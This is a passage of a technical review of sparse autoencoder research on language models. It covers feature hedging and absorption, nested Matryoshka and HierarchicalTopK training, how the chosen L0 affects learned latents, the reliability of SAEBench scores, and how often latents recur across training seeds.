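Their simplest example has one latent and two perpendicular features of strength 1. The general feature $f_1$ is present on 25% of inputs, and the specific feature $f_2$ is present on a fifth of those and never without $f_1$. The input is therefore $f_1$ alone 20% of the time and $f_1 + f_2$ 5% of the time. Let the latent's direction be $\cos\theta\, f_1 + \sin\theta\, f_2$, for both the encoder and the decoder, with no offsets. The expected squared error is

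$$0.20\,\sin^2\theta + 0.05\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

A latent that represents only $f_1$ has $\theta = 0$ and an error of 0.050. The error is lowest, at 0.038, when $\theta$ is about 13 degrees. At that angle, the latent's component along $f_2$ is 0.24 times its component along $f_1$, close to the ratio of about a quarter that Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found in their trained SAE. Including $f_2$ adds a small error on the 20% of inputs with only $f_1$, but removes more error on the 5% with both.

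A stronger sparsity penalty does not remove the error. The error does not change which inputs activate the latent, so L0 stays at 0.25, and the average L1 rises only from 0.250 to 0.255. When the features are merely correlated, a stronger penalty sometimes helps. When $f_2$ was present on 20% of inputs with $f_1$ and 10% of those without it, hedging occurred at an L1 coefficient of 0.001 but not at 0.1, because the mixed latent is also active on some inputs that contain only $f_2$, which increases the penalty. When $f_2$ was more common without $f_1$ than with it, the latent included a negative component of $f_2$, and a stronger penalty did not help. Adding a second latent removed the error in both correlated cases.

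When the features were independent, the latent represented $f_1$ correctly, but the decoder's constant offset included $f_2$ at a strength of 0.2, the probability that $f_2$ is present. The offset is added to every reconstruction, so it acts like a latent that is always active, and it shows the same hedging.

The two errors differ in ways that help tell them apart:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
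| Part of the loss that rewards it | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Latents for the features involved | Both features have one | One feature has none |
| Relation between the features | One implies the other, at least mostly | Any correlation |
| Effect on the general latent | Encoder subtracts the specific feature; decoder stays correct | Encoder and decoder both mix in the other feature |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | Worse | Better |

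To measure hedging in language models, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE on 250 million tokens, added 64 new latents, and trained it on another 250 million. They also continued training the original SAE on the same tokens as a control. If an old latent contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, its decoder direction should move along the new directions. Their hedging degree is the average over the $L$ old latents

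$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\lVert \text{Proj}(\delta_i, W_{new})\rVert - \lVert \text{Proj}(\delta_i, W_{rand})\rVert\Big)$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the difference between latent $i$ in the extended SAE and in the control, and the two terms are the lengths of its projections onto the 64 new directions and onto 64 random ones. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the hedging degree was highest in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer and fell as the width grew from 128 to 65,536, but it never reached zero. L0 affected it much less.

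A single latent added to one dictionary of 8,192 latents came to respond to CSS stylesheets in HTML pages. The old latent that lost the largest component along the new latent's direction responds to the HTML attribute "rel", which web pages use mainly to link such stylesheets. The toy example predicts hedging in general and specific pairs like this one.

The value of $h$ is harder to interpret than its trend. It rises with the number of added latents, up to about 250, so it has no absolute scale. Ordinary splitting would also contribute to it. In the base64 example, a single general latent points along the direction shared by letters and digits, without mixing in what distinguishes either. If we add a latent and the general one becomes the letter latent, its change has a component of length 0.20 along the new digit latent, although there was no hedging to correct. Some of the measured hedging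 may therefore be splitting, which could occur at any width.

Hedging also qualifies Bricken and colleagues' idea that a narrow dictionary usefully summarizes a wide one. The narrow dictionary's general latents may contain traces of other features that tend to occur in the same texts, and a description based on the latents' top examples would probably miss those traces.

### Training nested dictionaries

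Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian nesting dolls, are designed to keep the general latents intact as the dictionary widens. Bussmann and colleagues choose a series of sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, where the last is the full width, and require the first $m_1$ latents to reconstruct the activations on their own, then the first $m_2$, and so on:

$$L(x) = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m\rVert^2$$

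Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. A further term keeps latents from becoming permanently inactive, and BatchTopK controls the sparsity.

Suppose the "starts with S" latent is in the smallest group and the "short" latent is not. If the general latent is active on "short", the smallest group reconstructs $f_1$ and leaves a squared error of 1. If absorption has made the general latent inactive on "short", the smallest group reconstructs nothing and leaves a squared error of 2. Absorption now raises the loss by 1 each time the word occurs, which outweighs the gain in sparsity unless the pressure for sparsity is strong.

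This protection depends on the two latents falling into different groups. If the sizes are fixed and both latents first appear in the same group, every reconstruction contains either both or neither, so absorption still lowers the loss. Bussmann and colleagues also tried drawing the sizes at random for each batch, which eventually separates any pair.

On artificial data with a tree of features in 20 dimensions, an ordinary SAE absorbed parent features into their children, while a Matryoshka SAE of the same width recovered the tree almost perfectly. On Gemma 2 2B, with 40 latents active per token, Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than standard SAEs and decoder directions that were less similar to each other, but somewhat worse reconstruction. According to the post *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, the difference in reconstruction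 hardly affects the language model's predictions when the reconstruction replaces the original activations.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso point out a second drawback, which is that the smallest group is itself a narrow SAE and so it hedges. They tested this on a general feature with three specific ones, using a nested SAE whose smallest group was a single latent. When the loss of that group had a very large weight, the latent mixed in parts of the specific features. When the weight was zero, absorption kept the latent from firing on some inputs that contained the general feature. At a weight of 0.25, the two errors roughly cancelled. They started the SAE at the correct solution, so the result shows that this solution can be stable, but not that training would find it.

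No single weight works for all features. With specific features present in 2%, 20% and 50% of the general feature's occurrences, the best weight was 0.17, which still left some hedging of the most common specific feature and some absorption of the rarest.

Nesting also does not determine which general latents a run learns. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting does not guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels. Absorption does not obviously explain disagreement between seeds either, since the loss favors absorption in every run.

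### How reliable the scores are

To find a good balance in a real model, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK Matryoshka SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B. They gave each of the five groups a fixed multiple of the next larger group's weight, and trained ten seeds for each multiple. They scored the SAEs on SAEBench. A multiple of about 0.75, which gives the smallest group a weight of 0.32, did better than both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE on sparse probing, feature splitting and targeted probe perturbation (TPP). It also kept the absorption score low. Results on a related test, spurious correlation removal (SCR), were better with larger multiples, and they could not explain why the SCR and TPP results differed.

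A likely reason, given in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), is that neither test measures quality well. Both remove selected latents and check the effect on classifiers. TPP measures whether the removal damages one classifier without damaging the others, and SCR measures whether it removes a classifier's reliance on a misleading cue, such as gender when predicting a profession. Chanin trained SAEs on artificial data with known features, and so could compute how close each dictionary was to the true one. At the usual setting, the rank correlation between TPP and this closeness was −0.03. A perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. In Gemma 2 2B, both scores fell during training when the tests removed 500 latents. Chanin advises against using either test.

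The audit also found that most scores cannot separate similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each, and only seven of 34 measures reliably separated the variants. Four of the seven measured reconstruction. SAEBench's default sparse probing with one latent was not among the seven, and the best variant by that score was different for each seed. Averaging over ten seeds, as in the earlier study, removes much of this noise but cannot correct a test that measures the wrong thing. The case for a multiple of 0.75 therefore rests mainly on sparse probing and the first-letter scores.

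Chanin did not audit the absorption score, reasoning that it diagnoses a specific failure and does not measure overall quality. It is therefore unclear how large a difference in absorption must be to exceed noise. The score may be noisy because it uses sparse probing to choose the main latents. When Chanin repeated the default one-latent probing test on the same Gemma Scope dictionary with about 65,000 latents, the results varied enough that two SAEs would have to differ by 0.035 to be distinguishable. The score also uses only one task, and a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets was much steadier than the default version with five.

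In one respect, the absorption score is probably sounder than some of the measures that Chanin did audit. Shuffling the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope dictionary, so that each latent adds the wrong one, left the results of sparse probing and automated descriptions unchanged, because these tests depend only on when latents are active. The absorption score also depends on the direction a latent adds, so shuffling should change it. Chanin's artificial data would allow a direct test of the score, since 10,880 of its 16,384 features form trees in which specific features occur only with their general ones. One could count exactly how often a general latent is inactive when its feature is present and compare the count with the score.

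## How the sparsity level changes what is learned

Narrow dictionaries hedge because some features have no latent of their own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found that a dictionary with a latent for every feature makes much the same error if too few latents can be active at once. They argue that L0 has a correct value, the true L0, which is the average number of features present on one input. Most papers instead treat L0 as a free choice that trades sparsity against reconstruction.

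### Same width, different latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's smallest experiment uses artificial data with five perpendicular features, each present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. One feature, $f_0$, tends to occur together with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated. A BatchTopK SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. They then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, which BatchTopK allows because it fixes only the average L0.

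That SAE moved away from the correct solution. The latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of $f_0$, but no component of one another. When $f_0$ tended to occur without the other features, their latents gained a negative component of $f_0$ instead, and when the features were uncorrelated, the latents did not mix them. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the features at all. The two dictionaries have the same width, and one started training from the other's final solution, so the small difference in L0 accounts for their different latents.

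A reference to a latent therefore has to include the dictionary's L0. Gemma Scope has several dictionaries for each layer, site and width, so "latent 6510 of the 16,384-latent dictionary at layer 3" could refer to any of several directions. The latent that misses the word "short" is in the dictionary with an L0 of 59. Since the collection uses one seed, latent 6510 probably started from the same random direction in each of these dictionaries, but training with different sparsity penalties can change that direction in different ways.

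### Why a low L0 mixes features

A two-feature example from the paper shows what the SAE gains by mixing. Suppose $f_1$ and $f_2$ are perpendicular and have strength 1. On 40% of inputs $f_1$ occurs alone, on another 40% both occur, and on the rest neither does. The true L0 is 1.2, but the SAE may activate only one latent per input. If its second latent points along $f_2$, the squared error depends on the direction of the first:

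| Direction of the first latent | Error on $f_1$ alone | Error on both | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| $0.6 f_1 + 0.4 f_2$, scaled to length one | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The mixed latent has a cosine similarity of 0.83 with $f_1$, so the usual cutoff of 0.7 would count the two as the same latent. The SAE could reduce the error further, to zero, by pointing its second latent along $f_1 + f_2$. This is absorption, and it is possible because $f_2$ never occurs alone.

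Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove a general version for TopK SAEs without offsets. Let $A$ be the event that latent $i$ is active and feature $j$ is present, but latent $j$ misses the top $k$. If latent $i$ tilts slightly from $f_i$ towards $f_j$, by an amount $\varepsilon$, the expected squared error changes at the rate

$$\frac{dL}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P(A)\,\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A]$$

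where $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the strengths of the two features. Strengths are positive, so the error falls, and training leaves the correct dictionary even from a perfect start. When $k$ is well below the true L0, event $A$ happens for nearly every pair of latents, so nearly every latent mixes.

Taken literally, the formula predicts positive mixing between any two features that ever occur together. In the five-feature experiment, however, uncorrelated features did not mix, and negatively correlated ones mixed negatively. The difference probably arises because the formula has no offset. An SAE can put an excluded feature's average contribution into its offset, and tilting latent $i$ then helps only if that feature is more or less common than usual when latent $i$ is active. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso had already seen this in narrow dictionaries, where an independent feature ended up in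 the offset.

In their main experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with L0 values of 5, 11 and 18 on data with 50 perpendicular, randomly correlated features and a true L0 of 11. With an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered every feature. At 5, every latent mixed several features, and the latents for common features were affected most.

The SAE with an L0 of 5 nevertheless reconstructed the data better than a dictionary of the true features limited to the same L0, with a squared error of 2.73 compared with 4.88. Researchers usually compare SAE designs by plotting error against L0 and preferring the lower curve, which leads them to reject the correct dictionary when L0 is below its true value.

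### Why a high L0 leaves the dictionary undetermined

When too many latents are active, many dictionaries reconstruct the data equally well. Suppose two perpendicular features of strength 1 never occur together, but the SAE may use two latents per input. One latent along each feature reconstructs everything exactly. The reconstruction is still exact if each latent is tilted 20 degrees from its feature, away from the other latent, since the first feature is then 1.23 times the first latent plus 0.45 times the second. Any tilt below 45 degrees works, so a TopK or BatchTopK loss, which counts only reconstruction error, is the same for all these dictionaries. The starting weights then help determine which one training finds.

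In the 50-feature experiment, the SAE with an L0 of 18 also mixed features, but many of its latents were still correct. A low L0 damages more latents because it pushes almost every one away from the correct dictionary. A high L0 creates no such pressure, and the correct dictionary remains one of the best solutions, which some latents reach.

The same difference appears when L0 changes during training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started one SAE at an L0 of 20 and another at 2, moved both gradually to the correct value of 11 over 25,000 steps, and trained for 5,000 more. The SAE that started at 20 learned the correct features. The one that started at 2 kept many incorrect latents, apparently because it was stuck in a poor solution. This suggests that when the right L0 is uncertain, it is better to start too high and lower it.

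Their proof also has a consequence for TopK SAEs, which use exactly $k$ latents on every token. Even when $k$ equals the true L0, many tokens contain more than $k$ features, because the true L0 is only an average. If the 50 features occurred independently, about four inputs in ten would contain more than 11. On those inputs $k$ is too low, and on inputs with fewer features it is too high. BatchTopK avoids much of this problem because it fixes only the average number of latents per token across a batch. The researchers tested BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs and expect their conclusions to hold for TopK, but most studies of seed stability use TopK, for which there may be no single correct value of $k$.

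A sparsity penalty removes some of the ambiguity at high L0 because the penalty is lower for one active latent than for two. That may be why the L0 of JumpReLU SAEs stayed close to 11 on the same data over a wide range of penalty coefficients.

### Choosing an L0 for a real model

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of mixing in the dictionary itself. If many latents contain a component of the same feature, they point in slightly similar directions. The metric is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions $d_i$ in a dictionary of $m$ latents:

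$$c_{dec} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|$$

On the 50-feature data, this average was lowest at the true L0 of 11. Squeezing the 50 features into 40 dimensions made them overlap, but the average was still lowest near 11.

Mixing raises the metric much more than splitting does. If every latent contained a component of 0.2 along one shared feature, the cosine of each pair would rise by 0.04. If a dictionary of 32,768 latents were instead made up of families of ten with cosines of 0.7 within each family, the average would rise by only about 0.0002. A low value does not prove that the latents are right, because random directions unrelated to the model's features would also score only about 0.017 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. The metric is useful only for comparing SAEs trained in the same way at different L0 values.

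To apply it, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents at many L0 values, on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. For Llama, the curve had a clear minimum. For Gemma, it rose steeply at low L0 but was nearly flat over a wide range above that. They therefore recommend the "elbow", the point just before the steep rise. The elbow was at an L0 of about 200 in both models, and sparse probing on more than 100 classification tasks also worked best there.

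On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the metric was lowest at an L0 near 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. Most public SAEs on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing dictionaries, have an L0 below 100, which is too low according to the paper. The highest L0 target in Gemma Scope 2 is 150, but those dictionaries were trained on different models, and the elbow may be elsewhere for them.

The right L0 also depends on width. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 25 latents on the 50-feature data, the metric was lowest at an L0 near 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features present on an input. The latents still hedged at that L0. An L0 of 200 at 32,768 latents is therefore a poor guide to the right value at 16,384 or a million. Lieberum and colleagues compared Gemma Scope widths at equal L0, which puts the widest dictionary furthest below its suitable L0 and may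 explain some of the differences between widths.

The method has clear limits:

- It requires a full set of SAEs at different L0 values. An automatic version that adjusts L0 during training worked on artificial data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.
- The flat part of the Gemma curve gives no precise optimum, so the metric is better at ruling out values that are too low.
- A single L0 may not suit every latent. At an L0 of 750, the projections of activations onto the decoder directions suggested that some latents had become cleaner and others more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others.

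The idea of a true L0 also assumes that a model has a definite list of features. The paper's example is a token such as "Canada", which might contain "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". These could be counted as four features or forty, depending on how finely one divides them. The agreement between the elbow and the probing results is good evidence that very low L0 values harm these dictionaries, but weaker evidence that the models have about 200 features per token.

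### More splitting at low L0

L0 also affects how finely a dictionary divides a concept. Chanin and colleagues found that first-letter latents in Gemma Scope split more often at low L0. In the base64 example, two specific latents reconstruct the tokens as well as a general latent plus two difference latents, with one fewer active latent per token. This reduces the loss by 0.05 per token at the penalty used there, but by only 0.005 at a tenth of that penalty.

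With TopK, the effect depends on how many of the $k$ active latents are available for base64. With one, the general latent leaves a squared error of 0.16 and the specific latents leave none. With two, both dictionaries reconstruct the input exactly. A general latent in one dictionary may therefore correspond to several more specific latents in another of the same width but lower L0.

The measured trend may overstate the effect, because the main latent for a letter misses many words at low L0. A second latent can then raise the probe's F1 score by covering some of those words, even if it doesn't take over a coherent part of the concept.

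### Seed stability falls as k rises

The two errors make different predictions about seeds. Mixing at low L0 follows the correlations in the data, which are the same in every run, so two seeds could make similar mistakes. At high L0, the loss does not determine the directions, so seeds should disagree more. TopK dictionaries with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2 fit this pattern, according to Gerasimov and colleagues:

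| k | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| 48 | 0.882 | 56.0% | 8.0% |
| 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |

Reconstruction improves with every increase in $k$, while the stable share falls and the unstable share more than doubles. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that a smaller $k$ leaves fewer equivalent solutions that different seeds could lead to. In their JumpReLU SAEs, which have a sparsity penalty, the stable share changes much less, falling from 62.4% at an L0 of 29 to 60.2% at 93.

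The trend is more reliable than the individual percentages. Another table in the paper gives a stable share of 44.7% for the same layer and width, apparently also at $k=64$, so small differences between settings in separate experiments mean little.

On Pythia-70M, a smaller language model, the share of stable latents falls far more steeply as $k$ increases. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, after a billion training tokens, 64.2% of latents are stable at $k=64$, 55.7% at $k=128$ and 3.4% at $k=256$. The dictionaries have 8,192 latents, and the activation vectors have 512 dimensions.

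The last result looks like a breakdown in training rather than a continuation of the trend. At $k=256$, 69.3% of the latents never activate, compared with 0.17% at 64 and 1.4% at 128. Only about 1,750 latents are active often enough for the study to analyse, so these must account for nearly all 256 activations on each token. On average, each must be active on roughly one token in seven, compared with one in 125 at $k=64$, so the code is no longer sparse in any useful sense. Dead latents do not explain all of the instability, since only about 16% of the remaining latents are stable.

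Song and colleagues claim that agreement between seeds peaks at an intermediate $k$. They argue that a large $k$ makes the choice of latents ambiguous, while a small one makes the SAE represent concepts inconsistently. Both would lower PW-MCC and, in artificial data, the match with the true features. The GPT-2 and Pythia results show only the decline at larger $k$. There could still be a peak at or below about 32 on GPT-2 and 64 on Pythia-70M, but neither study tested values low enough to find one.

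The L0 with the highest agreement between seeds is not necessarily the correct one, because SAEs that mix the same correlated features will agree on the wrong latents. Song and colleagues chose the settings with the highest PW-MCC for their own SAEs, which could favour dictionaries that are too sparse if shared mixing raises agreement. The elbow near 200 and the high seed stability at 32 come from different models, so they do not directly contradict each other. Measuring both seed stability and decoder similarity across one set of L0 values would show whether the two criteria lead to the same choice of dictionary.

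### One dictionary for several sparsity levels

HierarchicalTopK, which Nikita Balagansky and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a single dictionary to work at several values of $k$. On each token, it ranks the selected latents by activation and asks the strongest few to reconstruct the activation vector on their own, then a larger group, and so on up to the full budget. With $\hat{x}_j$ for the reconstruction from the $j$ most active latents and $J$ for the set of budgets, the reconstruction loss has the form

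$$L(x) = \sum_{j \in J}\lVert x - \hat{x}_j\rVert^2$$

Matryoshka SAEs nest groups of latents by dictionary width, so the smallest group contains the same latents on every token. HierarchicalTopK instead nests latents by how strongly they activate on each token, so the strongest latents on one token may be inactive on the next. With HierarchicalTopK, a user can lower the number of active latents without switching dictionaries, and each latent keeps its direction.

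The smaller budgets also reduce the ambiguity that a large $k$ creates. In the example with two tilted latents, two active latents reconstruct each feature exactly, but using only one leaves a squared error of at least 0.12. Latents along the true features leave no error with either budget, so they have a lower combined loss.

On layer 7 of GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 71.6% of HierarchicalTopK latents were stable at an L0 of 64, compared with 52.2% for ordinary TopK. HierarchicalTopK explained slightly less variance (0.876 compared with 0.892). Lowering $k$ in ordinary TopK would not give as large a gain, since at $k=32$ it is worse on both measures than HierarchicalTopK at 64.

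Some of that added agreement could still come from errors shared across seeds. The smallest budgets are probably below the true L0, where mixing correlated features lowers the reconstruction error, and HierarchicalTopK includes the error at these budgets in its loss. Training it on the 50-feature data would test this, because there one can compare each latent with the correct direction as well as with its counterpart from another seed.

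## How many latents recur when only the seed changes

Estimates of the share of latents that recur when only the seed changes range from 30% to more than 90%. The studies used different models, widths, training lengths and tests for a match, and these differences account for much of the spread. The studies do not establish whether ReLU or TopK SAEs are more repeatable.

### The main measurements

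Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. Only 42% of the latents passed their strict test for a shared latent. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

Gerasimov and colleagues used a looser test and many more runs. On average, a latent in their 96 TopK SAEs for GPT-2 had a close decoder match in about 75% of the other runs. Few latents are near that average, because many recur in almost every run and a smaller, clearly separate group recurs in almost none.

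Song and colleagues measured the average similarity of matched latents (PW-MCC) instead of counting matches. Their best TopK SAEs reached 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on Gemma 2 2B.

| Study | Model and site | Width | Sparsity | Tokens | Seeds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, sixth MLP | 32,768 | TopK | 8 billion | 2 | 42% shared |
| Paulo and Belrose | The same | 32,768 | TopK | 8 billion | 9 | 35% found in only one run |
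| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream, layer 7 | 16,384 | TopK, *k* = 64 | 1 billion | 96 | Mean reappearance of 0.75 |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, residual stream, layer 8 | 16,384 | TopK, *k* = 20 | 500 million | 3 | PW-MCC of 0.82 |
| Song and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, residual stream, layer 12 | 65,536 | TopK, *k* = 80 | 500 million | 2 | PW-MCC of 0.79 |

Earlier studies of GPT-2, with narrower ReLU SAEs, had found that more than 90% of latents recur.

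### The nine-seed curve

In the first version of their paper, Paulo and Belrose took the 42% to mean that close to 60% of learned features may depend on the seed. Two runs are not enough to tell whether a latent without a counterpart is unique to its run or absent from the other by chance, so they trained seven more SAEs and matched latents between all 36 pairs of the nine.

They then asked how many latents remain unique as the group of runs grows. For groups of three, they took each of the 84 possible trios, used each member in turn as the base, and counted the base latents that had no counterpart in either of the other two runs. They averaged the 252 results and did the same for every group size from two to nine. The unique share falls from 58% with two runs to about 35% with nine.

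Why the fall is so slow becomes clear if each latent has its own chance of recurring. Let latent $i$ find a counterpart in a new run with probability $p_i$. After $n$ other runs, the expected share of the $m$ latents that are still without one is

$$U(n) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(1-p_i)^n$$

Latents must differ widely in their chance of recurring. If every latent had the same 42% chance, only $0.58^8$, or 1.3%, would lack a counterpart after eight other runs, but the measured share is 35%. Some latents must also have a small but nonzero chance of recurring. If 35% never recurred and the other 65% each had a 65% chance, the results would match both the 42% for two runs and the 35% for nine. But the share without a counterpart would already drop to 38% after three other runs and then hardly change, whereas the measured share keeps falling slowly.

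Paulo and Belrose fitted a power law to the share of latents that still lack a counterpart as more SAEs are trained. A plain power law falls toward zero, which would mean that every latent has a counterpart if enough SAEs are trained. A power law plus a constant, which levels off above zero, fitted significantly better. This suggests that some latents would never have a counterpart.

The fit is modest evidence for a floor because it has only eight points, all computed from the same nine runs, and the floor is beyond the range of the data. A latent that recurs in 5% of runs has a 66% chance of having no match in any of the eight comparisons, so the 35% includes latents that are rare rather than unique. The 95 comparisons by Gerasimov and colleagues distinguish the two better. In their main setting, 9.8% of latents recur in at most 5% of runs.

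If 35% of each 32,768-latent dictionary appears in no other run, the nine dictionaries together contain about 103,000 latents that appear in only one run, more than three times the width of a single dictionary.

Li found the same unevenness in the ablation test on vision models. The pass rates in the three settings were 12%, 41% and 70%. If all 640 sampled latents were equally likely to pass, we would expect fewer than one, about 18 and about 154 of them to pass in all four other seeds, but 50, 211 and 368 did.

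### Why 42% and 75% can both be right

The average reappearance probability equals the average share of a dictionary that has a match in one other run. The 75% for GPT-2 can therefore be compared directly with the 42% for Pythia-160M, except that they come from different tests.

Model choice and width explain little of the gap. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the residual stream of a Pythia-160M model trained on deduplicated text. Between 53% and 57% of the latents were stable, meaning they recurred in at least 95% of runs. These latents alone put the average match rate above 50%. Paulo and Belrose trained on eight times as many tokens, which should have raised their match rate.

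The remaining differences are the site, the number of active latents and the test. Paulo and Belrose found that MLP latents overlap more than residual-stream latents in GPT-2 and in SmolLM, another small language model, but not in Pythia. The site could explain some of the gap. The test probably matters more, because it also requires the encoder rows to match. In the digit SAEs of Jedryszek and Crook, a similar test removed nearly all matches. Running both tests on the released Pythia dictionaries would show how much the choice of test matters there.

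The PW-MCC of 0.82 is also more consistent with this than it seems. In the TopK dictionaries for which Song and colleagues compared descriptions, about 83% of matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58. The share above 0.7 can be no higher, so it is probably not far from the 75% for GPT-2. These dictionaries' low *k* of 20 also tends to favour agreement between seeds.

### Width, layer and model

Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap between seeds falls as the dictionary widens, if nothing else changes. Gerasimov and colleagues tested three widths at three layers of three models, and their results are more mixed. The table gives the narrowest and the widest dictionaries:

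| Model and layer | Stable at 16,384 | Stable at 65,536 | Unstable at 16,384 | Unstable at 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 4 | 33.9% | 38.7% | 21.9% | 8.8% |
| GPT-2, 7 | 44.7% | 43.2% | 8.0% | 5.1% |
| GPT-2, 10 | 48.4% | 43.3% | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-160M, 4 | 42.1% | 63.4% | 13.6% | 4.9% |
| Pythia-160M, 7 | 51.3% | 31.6% | 6.2% | 46.8% |
| Pythia-160M, 10 | 46.1% | 45.6% | 6.4% | 11.4% |
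| Gemma 2 2B, 7 | 65.3% | 58.8% | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 | 56.3% | 48.2% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 18 | 68.1% | 50.9% | 0.5% | 2.0% |

The wider dictionary has a smaller stable share in seven of the nine settings, which broadly supports Paulo and Belrose. But it has a larger unstable share in only five. In layer 7 of GPT-2, both shares fall, so more latents are in between. In layer 7 of Pythia-160M, the unstable share rises from 9.6% at 32,768 latents to 46.8% at 65,536. A jump that large at one layer looks more like a training failure, such as many latents becoming permanently inactive, than an ordinary effect of width.

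Song and colleagues offer a reason why width could have either effect. They trained SAEs on artificial data, so they could compare each dictionary with the true features. With 80 true features and 160 latents, the dictionaries matched the true features at 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. Several latents could represent the same feature about equally well, and different runs learned different ones. With 800 true features and 80 latents, both scores were lower, at 0.75 and 0.60, because each run could cover only some of the features. Agreement can therefore improve as a narrow dictionary grows and get worse once it has spare latents. Both cases in which the stable share rose with width are at layer 4, so the dictionaries there may still have been too narrow.

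When the number of training tokens is fixed, latents in wider dictionaries are also active less often on average. With a billion tokens and 64 active latents per token, the average latent is active about 3.9 million times in a dictionary of 16,384 latents, but just under a million times in one of 65,536. Some of the apparent effect of width may therefore come from undertrained latents.

The low figure for Llama 3 8B reflects several changes, including a larger model and a larger dictionary than for Pythia. Paulo and Belrose report that smaller models tend to have a higher proportion of shared latents. Yet in the narrow dictionaries, Gemma 2 2B has fewer unstable latents than the much smaller GPT-2 at every layer tested. This holds even after allowing for the size of the activation vectors. A Gemma dictionary of 65,536 latents has 28 latents per dimension, compared with 21 for a GPT-2 dictionary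 of 16,384, but its unstable share at each of its three layers is smaller than GPT-2's at any layer tested. Model size alone is therefore unlikely to explain the 30% figure for Llama.

Depth affects stability more clearly in some models than in others. In GPT-2, the share of unstable latents in the narrow dictionaries falls from 21.9% at layer 4 to 3.1% at layer 10, and in Gemma it falls from 4.2% to 0.5%. In Pythia-160M it hardly changes between layers 7 and 10. Paulo and Belrose similarly found nearly constant overlap across the middle layers, and lower overlap in the earliest layers and the last.

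Absorption also increases with width, but Paulo and Belrose argue that it is not the main cause of disagreement between seeds, because the other two settings they varied do not fit that explanation. Raising *k* reduces both absorption and agreement, and longer training increases both. They found no absorption in their own MLP dictionaries, though they note that the test was designed mostly for the residual stream.

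### Training length

Longer training makes dictionaries agree more. In their main GPT-2 setting, Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell early and then levelled off near 8%, while the stable share kept rising by smaller and smaller amounts.

The exact start of the plateau is unclear because the two tables that disagree on the stable share for this setting also disagree on the unstable share at a billion tokens, giving 9.8% and 8.0%. If 9.8% is correct, ten times as much training reduced the number of unstable latents from about 1,600 to 1,300. If 8.0% is correct, the extra training didn't reduce it. Either way, more than a thousand of the 16,384 latents still depend on the seed after 10 billion tokens.

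The plateau is evidence that stopping training too early is not the only reason seeds disagree. A shortage of data in one run cannot explain the disagreement either, because every run used the same activations in the same order. Paulo and Belrose attribute seed dependence to the loss having many local minima, and further training should not move an SAE from one minimum to another once it has settled.

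Song and colleagues stopped training much earlier, at 500 million tokens. Agreement rose throughout training for all seven kinds of SAE they compared, and their BatchTopK SAEs were still improving at the end. Longer training could change how the SAE types rank.

More training can reduce agreement between runs. When Song and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data with 16 true features, the ReLU SAEs' similarity to the true features rose to 0.72 and then fell to 0.63, and agreement between runs rose and fell too. The TopK SAEs kept improving until they recovered nearly every feature.

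### Whether ReLU or TopK dictionaries are more repeatable

Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty overlap more between seeds than TopK SAEs on GPT-2, even at similar sparsity. The same was true of Gated SAEs, which use separate calculations to decide whether a latent is active and how strongly. Gerasimov and colleagues also found ReLU SAEs the most stable. Song and colleagues found the opposite:

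| SAE type | PW-MCC on Pythia-160M | PW-MCC on Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.818 | 0.790 |
| BatchTopK | 0.766 | 0.740 |
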